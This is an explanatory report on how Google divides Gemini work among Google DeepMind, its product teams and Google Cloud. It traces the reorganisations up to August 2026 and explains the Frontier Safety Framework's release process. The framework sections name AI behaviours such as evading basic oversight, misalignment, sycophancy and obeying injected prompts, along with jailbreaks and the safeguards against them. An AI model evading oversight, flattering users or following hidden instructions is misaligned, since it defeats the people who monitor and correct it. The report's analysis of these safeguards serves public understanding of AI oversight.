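# How Google divides responsibility for its frontier AI models between Google DeepMind, its product teams and Google Cloud

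## The three parts of Google that handle frontier models

Google, the main subsidiary of the American holding company Alphabet, develops the Gemini family of AI models. Sundar Pichai is chief executive of both companies. Three parts of Google handle the models. Google DeepMind, its AI lab, builds them. The product teams behind public services such as Search, Chrome and Android put the models into those services. Google Cloud, which sells computing and software to organisations, also sells businesses and governments access to Gemini.

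The group that trains a model therefore often does not decide how it appears to users, what safeguards it has, or what customers pay. Google publishes no full organisation chart, so outsiders piece the arrangement together from staff memos, product announcements and press reports. Some parts are much better documented than others.

### Basic terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable at the time of its release. A general-purpose model can write, translate, program and interpret images, whereas older AI systems mostly did one job each. A frontier model may be well behind the newest models within a year.

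Such a model is essentially a very large set of numbers, which developers set through training. Software feeds the model text, images and other data, compares its predictions with what comes next, and adjusts the numbers to make later predictions slightly better. The main training run produces a model with broad knowledge that does not yet answer questions reliably or refuse dangerous requests. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves, including what it refuses.

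Google's *Progress Report* (2026), a public account of how the company governs its AI, describes two methods for this. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a scoring system grades them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Google also uses what it calls out-of-model mitigations, such as filters that screen a model's output and extra instructions that apply under certain conditions.

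The type of safeguard affects who is responsible for it. Post-training changes the model itself, so it affects every service that runs the same version. A filter is part of the software around the model, so Search could in principle use a different one from the Gemini app, the chatbot that runs on Gemini models.

Deployment is the use of a model. External deployment means use by people outside Google, and internal deployment means use by Google itself, for instance when its engineers have Gemini write code. Much external use passes through an API, which lets a developer's software send requests to a model and receive answers. For example, a travel company's app could send a customer's question to Gemini and show the reply, and the customer might never learn which model wrote it. Many of the products below also involve agents, which are AI systems that use tools such as a web browser or a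 code editor to work through tasks with many steps.

### Who owns what in December 2026

| Unit | Main work with Gemini | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Gemini models, frontier research, the Gemini app, AI Studio, Antigravity | Koray Kavukcuoglu (Demis Hassabis is chair) |
| Google Labs | Gemini Notebook (formerly NotebookLM), Flow | Josh Woodward in 2025; current position unconfirmed |
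| Search | AI Overviews, AI Mode, Search Live | Nick Fox, appointed October 2024 |
| Workspace | Gemini features in office software such as Meet | Unconfirmed |
| Android and Chrome | Gemini in the Chrome browser; API access in Android Studio | Unconfirmed |
| Google Cloud | Gemini Enterprise app, Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform (formerly Vertex AI) | Thomas Kurian |

The evidence is strongest for Google DeepMind. On 5 August 2026, Google published *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026), two letters to staff announcing a change in the lab's leadership. 9to5Google's *Demis Hassabis no longer DeepMind CEO to focus on new AGI role* (2026) quotes the main points. Kavukcuoglu, previously the lab's chief technology officer, took charge of it as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai. He is responsible for Gemini model development, frontier research, the Gemini app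 and the developer teams. Hassabis, previously the lab's chief executive, stopped running it day to day and became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist.

Kavukcuoglu, who heads the lab, will also continue as Chief AI Architect of Google as a whole, according to the passage of Hassabis's letter reproduced by the technology writer Gruber (2026). When Google created that post in 2025, Semafor's *Google names new chief AI architect to advance developments* described him briefing people around the company on where the models' abilities were likely to lead. He therefore also tells the product teams what to expect from the lab.

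It is less clear what "developer teams" covers. *谷歌AI人事动荡* (肖, 2026), a Chinese journalist's analysis of personnel changes in Google's AI business, places two tools under Google DeepMind. AI Studio is a website where developers try out Gemini and buy access to its API, and Antigravity is a programming tool in which agents do much of the coding. Google's *100 things we announced at I/O 2026* (2026) is consistent with this placement but doesn't confirm it. Google offered the new Gemini 3.5 Flash model through Antigravity, AI Studio and Android Studio on the same day, but described the tools by function and not by the unit in charge. The placement is very likely right, though the evidence for it is a general phrase in a memo and one press account.

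Google's corporate blog lists Google Labs and Google DeepMind as separate groups. Google Labs makes newer and more experimental products, including Flow and NotebookLM. NotebookLM, the better known of the two, can turn a user's text into a podcast-like conversation. Google renamed it Gemini Notebook in July 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google rebrands NotebookLM as Gemini Notebook, focusing on ecosystem and accessibility* (2026).

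The two groups overlap at the top. Josh Woodward was head of Google Labs and had overseen the creation of NotebookLM when Google moved him into the lead role at Gemini in April 2025, Semafor reported. In his August 2026 letter, Hassabis mentions a "Josh" among Google DeepMind's executives, presumably Woodward. It is unclear whether he still runs Google Labs as well.

In *The AI opportunity*, a note to staff from October 2024, Pichai (2024) put Nick Fox in charge of the division that contains Search, advertising, maps and shopping. The note is the best source for Search, but it is two years old, so it is weaker evidence for December 2026 than the August letters are for the lab. Search uses Gemini in AI Overviews (written summaries that appear with the search results), AI Mode (a conversational form of search) and Search Live (which answers spoken questions).

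Workspace, Google's package of office software, is only partly a consumer product, because the customer may be an employer and the users its staff. For example, Google Workspace made Gemini in Chrome, an assistant inside the browser, available both to people with personal accounts and to organisations on Workspace plans. The assistant was on by default, but an organisation's administrator could switch it off for everyone or for chosen groups. An employee's access can therefore depend on the employer's settings, while someone with a personal account decides alone whether to use the assistant.

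Google Cloud has two main Gemini products with confusingly similar names. Kurian (2025), Google Cloud's chief executive, launched the Gemini Enterprise brand in October 2025 in *Introducing Gemini Enterprise*. Google Cloud now lists the Gemini Enterprise app, which employees use at work, separately from the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, which organisations use to build and manage their own agents. The platform succeeds Vertex AI, Google Cloud's older service for developing software with AI models. Campus Technology's *Google Intros New Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* (2026) called the change a significant rebranding and said it also brought newer tools for connecting, supervising and securing agents.

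Google Cloud designs software around the model as well as selling access to it. Delahunty and Gerstenhaber (2026), a vice president of engineering and a vice president of product management, announced the expanded system in April 2026 in *The new Gemini Enterprise*. Google Cloud has kept adding to the range, and in October *Gemini at Work 2026* (Kurian, 2026) introduced a "Gemini agent" for businesses.

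The names may be changing again. In early December 2026, two Google posts about new models directed companies to "Gemini for Business", though one wrote "business" in lowercase. Releasebot, a service that collects software announcements, reproduces both posts in its *Gemini Updates & Release Notes*. The phrase could be a new name for Gemini Enterprise or a loose label for everything Google sells to companies.

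### Where the three-way division breaks down

Broadly, Google DeepMind builds the models, the product teams distribute them and Google Cloud sells them. The biggest exception is that Google DeepMind also runs a consumer chatbot and a business that serves software developers. When Pichai moved the Gemini app team into Google DeepMind in 2024, he argued that closer contact would improve feedback, get new models into the app faster and make post-training more efficient. These reasons would also apply to some extent to Search and the cloud business, but Google has kept both outside the lab.

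Google DeepMind also works directly with outside companies. Aira, whose app connects blind and partially sighted people to human interpreters over live video, tested a Gemini feature that monitors a camera feed and gives a spoken alert when the scene changes. In a Google announcement of 2 December, carried by Releasebot, Aira's chief technology officer said his engineers worked side by side with Google DeepMind on the feature. His account puts the lab's staff in direct contact with a business customer, which is work the simple scheme would leave to Google Cloud. Google chose the testimonial for a product launch, however, so it is no guide to how well such partnerships usually go.

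Google DeepMind's research can also become a Google Cloud product. One example is AlphaEvolve, a Gemini-powered agent that searches for better algorithms. A customer supplies a working program and a goal, and the agent tries out improvements and returns code that people can read. According to Google's *The latest AI news we announced in July 2026* (2026), all Google Cloud customers can now use it on the Agent Platform.

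### Functions that all the units share

Some work belongs to no single product. Google has a Trust and Safety organisation, whose vice president, Laurie Richardson, wrote the foreword to the Google progress report. The company also maintains common content policies and a Prohibited Use Policy, which sets out what people may not do with its AI services. Specialists in Google's Content Adversarial Red Team attack its systems as a malicious user might, to find failures that standard tests miss. The team completed more than 350 of these exercises in 2025, on text, audio, images, video and agents. This figure does not measure how many serious problems the team found or how many of them delayed a launch.

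A forum inside Google DeepMind approves the release of models, while applications go through central expert risk reviews and various forums of their own. The AGI Futures Council sits above both, and its members come from Google's senior management and Alphabet's board. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work.) The Council advises on long-term risks and opportunities, and Google does not list approving individual launches among the Council's tasks.

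The other big shared function is infrastructure, which covers data centres, networks and the chips inside them, including the tensor processing units (TPUs) that Google designs. The organisational boundaries here do not match the technical ones. AI Studio, for example, is the lab's product, but 肖 notes that the models behind it run on Google's cloud infrastructure. A developer can deal only with the lab's website and still depend on machines that serve the rest of the company and its cloud customers.

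### One model, four routes to a user

Gemini 4 Neon is an example of this arrangement. *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the model on 18 November 2026 as a cheaper way to get frontier-level performance in coding and analysis. Neon sits between Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google recommends for the hardest reasoning, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which is built for speed. Google DeepMind trained all three models, and what happens after training depends on how they reach users.

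**The Gemini app.** Google DeepMind runs the Gemini app, so the lab is responsible for both the model and the product around it. Neon began rolling out in the app on the day it was announced, according to ケータイ Watch's *グーグル、推論の深さとコスト効率を両立した新AIモデル「Gemini 4 Neon」を発表 APIやGeminiアプリで提供* (2026), a Japanese news report. The customers are individuals who subscribe to Google AI Pro or Google AI Ultra, the company's paid consumer plans. The same subscription also gives them access to Neon in AI Studio, Antigravity and Search, so the lab shares these customers with the rest of Google.

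**Search.** Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google AI Mode Gets Gemini 4 Neon For Subscribers* that subscribers got Neon in AI Mode on 3 December, fifteen days after the launch. Robby Stein and Rajan Patel, who work on Search, made the announcement rather than the lab. Subscribers could pick Neon from a menu that also included Hydrogen, which Google offers to all Search users. Stein promised direct answers with fresh information and links to the web, so the quality of an answer depends on both Neon and Google's search system. The Search team runs the service and holds the relationship with users, who may only want to look something up and not care which model replies. There is no public explanation for the fifteen-day gap, which could be due to engineering work, a further review, the cost of running the model or scheduling.

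**AI Studio.** Developers could also start using Neon on 18 November. Using it through the API requires the paid tier, whereas Hydrogen is open on every tier, according to the Google post that Releasebot reproduces. Google DeepMind runs AI Studio, whose customers are developers. If a developer builds a homework app on Neon, the pupils who use it are the developer's customers. Google sees the app's API requests, but it has no account with the pupils and may know little about who they are. Safeguards that depend on knowing the user, such as age checks, therefore fall largely to the developer.

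**Google Cloud.** The same post offers Neon to "enterprise teams" through Gemini for Business. The cloud business runs this service, and its customers are organisations with contracts. 肖 reports that Google Cloud, not the lab, controls the packages, prices, compliance arrangements and sales for Gemini in the enterprise market. The users are usually the organisation's employees or its own customers, who don't deal with Google directly, much as with AI Studio. A company that wants Neon inside its own software can therefore approach either of two Google units for the same underlying model.

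The order in which the routes open also varies. When Google announced Gemini 4 Live, a model for spoken conversation, on 2 December, it was already in the Gemini app and had begun to reach Search, and developers could try a preview. For businesses, the announcement in Releasebot listed it only as "coming soon".

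## How the boundaries moved between 2014 and 2026

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI lab founded in 2010, in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. For the next nine years, the lab remained somewhat separate from the rest of the company. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) reports that people inside Google tended to see it as a group whose ideas might not be directly useful in a Google product.

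DeepMind's founders wanted the lab's separation from Google to be legally binding. In May 2021, The Wall Street Journal reported that the lab's leaders had negotiated with Google for years over an independent legal structure, and that one option was the kind used by non-profit groups. The leaders argued that no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Google ended the talks, and the lab's managers informed staff that spring.

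A separate legal structure could have given DeepMind rights that Google's managers could not remove on their own. Without one, the lab's independence depended on what those managers wanted. Pichai has since redrawn the lab's boundaries several times, needing only a memo to staff each time.

Cai (2026), in *Exclusive-Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*, describes the period since 2014 as a gradual loss of autonomy for the lab. Cai, a Reuters journalist who interviewed seven people with knowledge of Gemini's development, attributes this loss to Google's wish to put the lab's AI into more of its software and earn more from it. But the lab's gains in those years included most of Google's model building and a chatbot with more than 950 million monthly users.

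### The 2023 merger with Google Brain

By early 2023 Google had two leading groups of AI researchers, DeepMind and the Brain team in Google Research, and was trying to catch up with OpenAI, a much smaller company. Google Research had invented the transformer, the design behind both OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's first chatbot, Bard.

Alphabet changed how it accounted for DeepMind before it reorganised the lab. DeepMind had been one of the "Other Bets", Alphabet's group of more speculative businesses. In February 2023 Alphabet announced that it would count DeepMind among its corporate costs from that year, because other parts of the company were now using the lab's technology, Alba and Love reported. No staff moved, but Alphabet now treated DeepMind as a cost of running the whole company rather than as a long-term bet.

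The merger followed on 20 April, when Pichai and Hassabis announced in *Google DeepMind* that Brain and DeepMind would become one unit with Hassabis as chief executive. Pichai expected a single team with Google's computing resources behind it to make much faster progress, and promised that it would build more capable systems "more safely and responsibly". In *Announcing Google DeepMind*, Hassabis told his own staff that the two groups were joining forces.

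But Hassabis shared control of the most important project with Jeff Dean, who had led Google's AI research. Dean became Google's chief scientist and reported to Pichai, not to Hassabis. Two unnamed people told Alba and Love that Dean would no longer manage large teams. Pichai also asked him to head the company's most critical AI projects, beginning with a series of models that could handle several kinds of data, such as text and images. That series became Gemini.

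Google Research remained separate after the merger, under a different executive, James Manyika, and kept its work on algorithms, privacy, quantum computing and health. It also kept responsible AI, the study of how AI systems can cause harm and how to prevent it, though that work has since moved more than once.

### The transfers of 2024

The merger left some model building in Google Research. More than one group could therefore offer a model to the same product team, and those groups were using scarce computing power on overlapping work. In an April 2024 memo, *Building for our AI future*, Pichai moved all the remaining model-building teams into Google DeepMind. His reasons were that the heaviest computing work would happen in one place and that each of Google's product divisions would have a single point of access to the models.

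The present division of labour dates most clearly from this 2024 memo. The 2023 merger had combined two research groups, and the memo made the resulting lab the supplier of models to the rest of the company, including the product divisions. Google Research kept computing systems, the foundations of machine learning, and applied science.

Pichai also moved the Responsible AI teams from Google Research into Google DeepMind to put them closer to the people building and scaling the models. Other responsibility teams had recently moved to the company-wide Trust and Safety organisation. Pichai thought the two moves would make it clearer who was accountable at each stage. They also split the work between specialists close to the model developers and others closer to the products.

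The Gemini app team moved next. Until October 2024 it belonged to Knowledge & Information, the division responsible for Search and advertising. Peers's column *Google Fixes AI Structural Flaw*, in the technology publication The Information, called this arrangement a flaw that had held Google back against OpenAI. The division also had some reason to be cautious about the app, because a chatbot that answers questions directly may take users away from search pages that carry advertisements.

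Pichai did not mention that difficulty. One gain he did name, more efficient post-training, probably depends on better feedback. The lab can use conversations in the app to find and correct cases where a model misunderstands people or refuses harmless requests. While the app was in another division, the lab needed that division's help both to learn about such problems and to release the improved model.

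In the same memo, Pichai moved the teams working on Google Assistant for phones and homes, an older voice assistant, to the Platforms & Devices division so that they would be closer to the products they were building for. Google thus put the chatbot team in the lab with the model but the Assistant teams with the hardware, presumably because that was what each team most needed to work with.

The lab's gains in 2024 may have another explanation. Constantin (2026), in *Google just moved its AI crown from London to California*, writes that Hassabis demanded and got more control after Gemini's image generator failed that year. Both transfers into the lab fit this account, although neither of Pichai's memos mentions the failure. By then the press had noticed the change in the lab's character. PYMNTS, for example, ran the headline *Google Reportedly Moving DeepMind From Research to AI Products*.

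### Developers and a chief AI architect in 2025

In January 2025 the teams behind AI Studio and the Gemini API joined Google DeepMind. Logan Kilpatrick, who led product work on AI Studio, announced the move on X and presented it as a way to get research to developers faster. The reasoning resembles Pichai's case for the Gemini app. Developers try a new model within hours of its release and complain quickly when it breaks their software, so their feedback is useful to the people training the next one.

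After these moves the lab could reach both consumers and programmers directly. Search, Android, Workspace and the other large products were still outside the lab, but they also needed to adopt each new version of Gemini. Google left the product teams where they were and appointed a person to connect them with the lab.

Pichai made Kavukcuoglu chief AI architect in 2025, according to a memo Reuters obtained. *Google Recruits New AI Bosses, But Employees Are Told To Leave*, a summary of the Reuters story by the Indonesian outlet VOI, says Pichai wanted him to get models into Google's products more quickly and efficiently. He would move from London to California.

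Kavukcuoglu now reported to Pichai as chief AI architect, a senior vice president role, and still reported to Hassabis as the lab's chief technology officer. Dean's position had been similar in 2023, when he too worked on Gemini and reported to Pichai. Unlike Dean, Kavukcuoglu also had authority inside the lab, as Hassabis's deputy.

Four of Cai's sources said that over the following months some of the lab's leaders lost influence and Kavukcuoglu became the main person deciding Gemini's direction. Five sources said he had taken over model development more than a year before August 2026. So much of the transfer of power probably took place in 2025, while his job title was officially about products.

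### The August 2026 reorganisation

On 5 August 2026 Google made the transfer official. Hassabis moved from chief executive to chair, and Kavukcuoglu took over the lab. Kavukcuoglu, who previously had two managers, now reports only to Pichai.

Kavukcuoglu had been at the lab for 13 years and had started its deep learning team, Pichai and Hassabis wrote. He also led the work on WaveNet, which generates realistic speech, and DQN, which learned to play video games. The lab's new head therefore came from its research side, although his most recent job was serving the product teams.

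Kavukcuoglu did not inherit the title of chief executive and would instead run the lab as a senior vice president, according to *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026). *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (Axios, 2026) reported that some of the lab's employees took this as a sign that the lab was losing influence within Google. Constantin, however, called Kavukcuoglu's direct line to Pichai the real promotion. These views are compatible, because Kavukcuoglu gained power as an individual while the lab he runs now looks more like an ordinary division of Google.

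Dean's departure became public on the same day. After 27 years at Google, he left with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le to found Discovery Loop, which aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. Dean and Vinyals were Gemini's two original technical co-leads. A third co-lead, Noam Shazeer, had already gone to OpenAI. Constantin noted that this left Kavukcuoglu as the only co-lead still at Google.

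Alphabet is a founding investor in Discovery Loop and will supply it with cloud computing, so people who had helped to lead Gemini in effect became customers of Google Cloud. Discovery Loop is a public benefit corporation, which commits itself to a public purpose as well as to profit. Nolan reported that Dean told The New York Times that working outside a public company would leave the team freer to make choices that were not purely in the company's financial interest.

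A Google spokesperson told Axios that the Hassabis and Dean announcements were unconnected. The two men's reasons may have been unrelated, but staff and investors had to absorb both announcements at once. Nolan (2026) wrote in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that news of Dean's exit broke minutes after employees heard about Hassabis. According to Cai, most of the lab's staff learned of the leadership change only as it became public. Alphabet's shares fell by 4 or 5 per cent that day, depending on the report.

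Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu held a meeting for the whole lab the next day. They said that daily work would stay the same and that Kavukcuoglu would remain in charge of Gemini, three people with direct knowledge of the meeting told Cai. The two leaders also said that several nontechnical teams would leave the lab and report to corporate Google.

### Why Hassabis stepped back

Hassabis presented the change as his own decision. He wrote in his letter to staff that AGI was close and that he wanted "the time and space to focus on the big picture". He planned to work on long-term strategy and spend more time at Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company, which he also leads. He has long regarded human health as the most important use of AI. Pichai added that the two of them had long been discussing such a role.

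Much of the press reporting supports this. According to a Semafor report that Constantin summarises, Hassabis had been withdrawing from daily management for about a year and passing Gemini and consumer AI to Kavukcuoglu. Peers argued in *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession* that the announcement meant little, because Kavukcuoglu was already running the lab from day to day. Two of Cai's sources said the withdrawal began even earlier, when Hassabis handed the management of Gemini to deputies soon after launching the project in 2023.

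The other explanation is that Google's leaders wanted a lab that concentrated on beating its rivals, and that Hassabis was not the person to run it. This account centres on Sergey Brin, a Google co-founder who has no executive title but still has great influence. In April 2026 Anthropic previewed its Claude Mythos model, and Brin told hundreds of employees at a meeting that the lab had to move faster. He had also been urging important AI staff to commit fully to Gemini. Cai's sources said that he backed Kavukcuoglu and that he used his standing to steer resources towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI without human help.

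Under Hassabis, the lab pursued a wider range of research than its competitors did. A 2025 Reuters investigation found that he had worked against some projects that could have brought Alphabet new revenue or strengthened its position in the AI race, though his allies at Google denied that he neglected the business. In a post quoted by Axios, Dan Shipper, who runs an AI subscription company, argued that Google needed to catch up in coding but that Hassabis cared more about other research, such as world models, which are AI systems that learn how an environment behaves.

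Google had a motive for the change of leadership. Its next flagship model was late, and the lab had lost senior researchers to competitors, including the Nobel laureate John Jumper, who went to Anthropic. Pichai wrote in his own memo that the company had to "accelerate all this work". But Google did not attribute the change to the delays, and it declined to answer Reuters's questions about Brin's role or the changes to the lab's structure.

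The evidence for the second account is uneven. Several people independently described the shift of influence to Kavukcuoglu, but only one told Cai that Kavukcuoglu had Brin's support. Even if that person is right, Brin could have supported a successor without forcing out the incumbent. The gradual handover fits both accounts, since it could have happened whether the incumbent wanted to return to science or his colleagues were taking his duties from him.

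Hassabis's account of his own motives is therefore credible, and nothing public contradicts it. The case that the lab lost autonomy is stronger because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. The lab's new head has a lower title than his predecessor and works at Google's headquarters in California, and some of the lab's teams were to report to corporate Google. These changes would reduce the lab's independence even if Hassabis had asked for all of them.

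### The teams that were to leave the lab

Cai's report did not name the nontechnical teams, but later coverage identified one group that was leaving the lab. As part of a wider reorganisation, Google planned to move an AI responsibility team of roughly 90 people to its global affairs organisation in early September, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). Global affairs handles lobbying and public policy.

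The team is probably one of those that Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu had in mind, since the timing and destination fit. But "nontechnical" is a poor description of its work. Its members tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studied how people interact with chatbots, including the psychological effects. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* summarises the Wall Street Journal story that reported these details. The Journal saw an internal email and posts on a staff message board. The other teams that the two men had in mind remain unidentified.

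Some members of the team feared that they would lose access to the Gemini developers' work and might then not know which questions to ask about a new model. They also worried that their research would be less independent in a division whose job is to promote Google's interests to governments. A few asked to transfer to research teams that were staying in the lab, and Google refused.

Google replied that many of its teams work on safety and that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would strengthen their influence on models and products. This doesn't quite address the staff's complaint, which was about their distance from the people who build Gemini.

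The change is also hard to reconcile with Google's earlier reasoning. In April 2024 Pichai moved responsible AI teams into the lab so that they would be near the model builders. It is unclear how many members of those teams were in the team of 90, and Google may have learned since then that scattered teams work badly. Still, if being close to the developers was valuable in 2024, Google gave up a benefit when it ended that arrangement, and its public statement did not explain why the change was worth the loss.

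The reports appeared before the planned date of the move, so they are evidence of what Google intended and what staff feared would happen to their work. The outcome may be better or worse than staff feared. Google has other people who test models for dangerous abilities, so the transfer of this team does not by itself show that such testing became weaker.

### What moved and what stayed put

| Work | Earlier home | Entered the lab | Position after the 2026 changes |
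|---|---|---|---|
| Brain team's research | Google Research | April 2023 | Google DeepMind |
| Other model building | Google Research | April 2024 | Google DeepMind |
| Responsible AI | Google Research | April 2024 | Partly unclear; a team of about 90 was due to join global affairs |
| Gemini app | Knowledge & Information | October 2024 | Google DeepMind |
| AI Studio and the Gemini API | Elsewhere in Google | January 2025 | Google DeepMind |
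| Search | Knowledge & Information | Never | Knowledge & Information |
| Sales of Gemini to organisations | Google Cloud | Never | Google Cloud |

Most of the work that moved into the lab is either building Gemini or giving its builders quick feedback on how well it works, and Google has left that work under the lab's control. The work that was due to leave consisted of support functions and a team that studied the risks of the lab's own models. Authority over the lab has also moved, from a chief executive in London to a senior vice president in California whose other job is to serve the rest of Google. The lab therefore does more for Google than it did in 2023 and has less say over its own affairs.

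Google Cloud's position has barely changed. In his memos from 2023, 2024 and August 2026, Pichai did not take any sales teams or business products away from it. Google has never publicly explained why, but the likely reason is that selling to organisations requires contracts, technical support and a sales force, which Google Cloud already had and a research lab would have needed to build. The closeness to users that Pichai wanted for the Gemini app also matters less for customers who sign up for years and dislike sudden changes.

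Google Cloud once dealt with two research groups but now depends on a single lab for Gemini, which also competes with it for computing power. One of Cai's sources said that senior leaders in the cloud business expected Kavukcuoglu's appointment to ease their disputes with the lab over chips.

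## How a Gemini model is approved for release

Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves each new Gemini model before release, according to the progress report that Google published in February 2026.

Google considers many kinds of harm before a launch, including risks to children and breaches of its content policies. Its most detailed public rules, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), cover only the most serious risks, such as help with biological weapons. Google published the first version in May 2024 and version 3.1 on 17 April 2026.

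Google decides which dangerous capabilities to look for, tests whether a model has them, adds safeguards if it does, and then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Google acknowledges in the framework that its assessments will often be partly subjective.

### Which dangers count

The process starts with Google's researchers identifying how a model could contribute to serious harm. They have settled on four areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and a combined category for AI research and misalignment. A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

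For each area, the researchers write scenarios and identify the minimum capability a model would need for the harm to happen. That minimum becomes a critical capability level (CCL). Version 3.1 added tracked capability levels (TCLs) for two areas to cover significant but not severe harm.

| Area | Threshold | What a model at this level does | Recommended security level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | CCL | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
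| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | TCL | Helps the same people enough to create a material risk of significant harm | None given |
| Cyberattacks | CCL | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation | CCL (exploratory) | Substantially and systematically changes beliefs and behaviour where the stakes are high | 2+ |
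| AI research: acceleration | CCL | Has sped up AI development well beyond historical rates | 3 |
| AI research: automation | CCL | Can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | 4 |
| Stealth and situational awareness | TCL | Understands its situation and evades basic oversight so well that Google can't rule out its seriously undermining human control | None given |

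The security levels come from a scale by RAND, an American research organisation, and describe how well a developer protects a model's weights (the numbers set in training) against theft. Anyone who steals the weights can remove the safeguards. Google added level 2+ to the scale, with extra protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Until April 2026 Google recommended only level 2 for the three kinds of misuse.

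None of these thresholds contains a number. Version 2.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of substantial acceleration, and one of its cyber thresholds required a model to cut the cost of a serious attack by a factor of ten or more. Version 3.0, published that September, contained neither figure.

One argument for dropping the numbers from the thresholds is that there is no agreed way to measure the speed of AI progress, and a precise figure can give false confidence. But a threshold without a number is easier to argue about after the test results are in, and Google decides whether a model has crossed it.

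### Early warnings

Google measures a model against the thresholds with what it calls early warning evaluations. These test for the specific dangers in Google's scenarios, unlike the general benchmarks that companies quote at launches. For example, Google might test cyber ability by asking the model to break into a simulated network.

The testers try to bring out the model's full abilities. They may give it extra software tools or more computing power for reasoning, because outsiders will do the same once they have access. A test of the model alone could miss abilities that appear only when somebody builds a good agent around it.

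Google does not run the full set of tests continuously, so it also sets an alert threshold slightly below each CCL. A model that reaches this threshold may still be below the CCL, but it is close enough that it or a later version might reach the CCL before the next assessment. Google then examines the model more closely, with outside experts if needed, and draws up a response plan.

The plan will usually consist of safeguards. But if Google concludes that the model is still far from the CCL and that its risk remains acceptable, the plan may instead change the alert threshold. This is reasonable when a test has turned out to be too easy. It also means that Google can decide that a threshold its own model reached was set too low, and the framework does not require anyone outside the company to agree.

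When Google assesses whether a model could help with weapons or cyberattacks, it has to allow for attackers who may work harder than its own testers to draw out a dangerous ability. But it doesn't expect any outside group to put much more effort than Google itself into using AI to speed up AI research. For that risk, it therefore allows itself to use its own rate of progress as evidence, alongside tests of the model.

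### Safeguards and the remaining risk

If tests show that a model is below every CCL and TCL, the framework treats its risk as acceptable and requires no further steps, such as a residual risk assessment or a safety case. Google's other safety policies still apply.

A model that has reached a threshold needs safeguards of two kinds. Security measures protect the weights. Deployment measures limit what people can do with the model, or what the model can do unprompted, and Google's examples include:

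- post-training that teaches the model to refuse certain requests;
- monitoring of how people use it, and action against abusive accounts;
- detecting and fixing jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's refusals;
- checking users' identities;
- paying outsiders who find flaws.

The lab does post-training itself, but identity checks and account bans depend partly on whichever part of Google manages the customer's account, which for a business may be Google Cloud. The lab may therefore approve a model based on safeguards that another part of Google has to operate. The framework does not assign any safeguard to a particular unit.

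Google next tests the safeguards and estimates the residual risk, which is what remains with them in place. For misuse, it may consider how well the safeguards work, how likely and how severe misuse would be, how widely it plans to release the model, what rival models already offer, and how often people have attempted such misuse. Google can therefore approve a private trial for a few organisations with weaker safeguards than it would require for a launch to everyone who uses Search.

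A model that has reached a CCL also needs a safety case, a written argument that Google has reduced the severe risks to an acceptable level. For a TCL, the residual risk assessment is enough.

The last step is to accept or reject the risk. An external release may go ahead only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the residual risk acceptable. Google considers safeguards adequate if the evidence suggests they have reduced the added likelihood of harm to an acceptable level. This test is close to circular, because the framework never defines how much added harm would be too much. Google asks for safeguards proportionate to the risk and describes the aim as "balancing safety with innovation".

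Google continues to monitor a model after release and may revise the safety case if, for instance, an incident shows that a safeguard is weaker than Google thought. Any material change goes back to the same governance function. If a model reaches a CCL and poses a material risk to public safety that Google has not mitigated, the company aims to inform the relevant authorities.

### When a new version needs another assessment

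Google requires a full assessment before the first external deployment of a new frontier model. A later version needs another only if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and Google also believes that the improvement could undermine its reasons for accepting the model's risk. Google updates its models often, and fully assessing every version would be slow.

The second condition is new in version 3.1. Under version 3.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), a material gain in capability was enough to require another risk assessment. Google explained that such a gain might affect its earlier reasoning, and version 3.1 makes that possibility an additional test.

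Suppose an update makes a model much better at translating poetry. Version 3.0, read strictly, would have required a fresh assessment. Version 3.1 lets Google skip this unnecessary work on the grounds that poetry has little to do with weapons. Broader improvements, such as better reasoning, are harder to judge because they could matter in every area, so Google has to guess what a full assessment would find when deciding whether to run one.

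After a round of post-training, staff compare the new version with the last version that had a full assessment. They look at its origin, its size, the kinds of data it handles and its scores on general benchmarks. They may also run lighter versions of the early warning evaluations.

The definition of a new model also matters for approval. Google treats versions as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same foundational training run, regardless of version number.

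### Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro

Google tested Gemini 3, for example, under version 3.0 of the framework, against thresholds that included a then-new one for harmful manipulation. At launch, it published a report with the results and its reasons for considering the model safe to deploy. Google gave the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, early access to the model and obtained assessments from outside firms, including Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode.

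Google described these as its most comprehensive safety evaluations up to that time. It found that Gemini 3 was less prone to sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), better at resisting prompt injections (malicious instructions hidden in material a model reads) and better protected against use in cyberattacks.

These are improvements in how the model behaves and how well Google protects it. A CCL concerns what the model could do for a determined attacker if that protection failed. A model can improve on every behavioural measure while becoming more dangerous in this sense, so the gains alone would not have justified the release.

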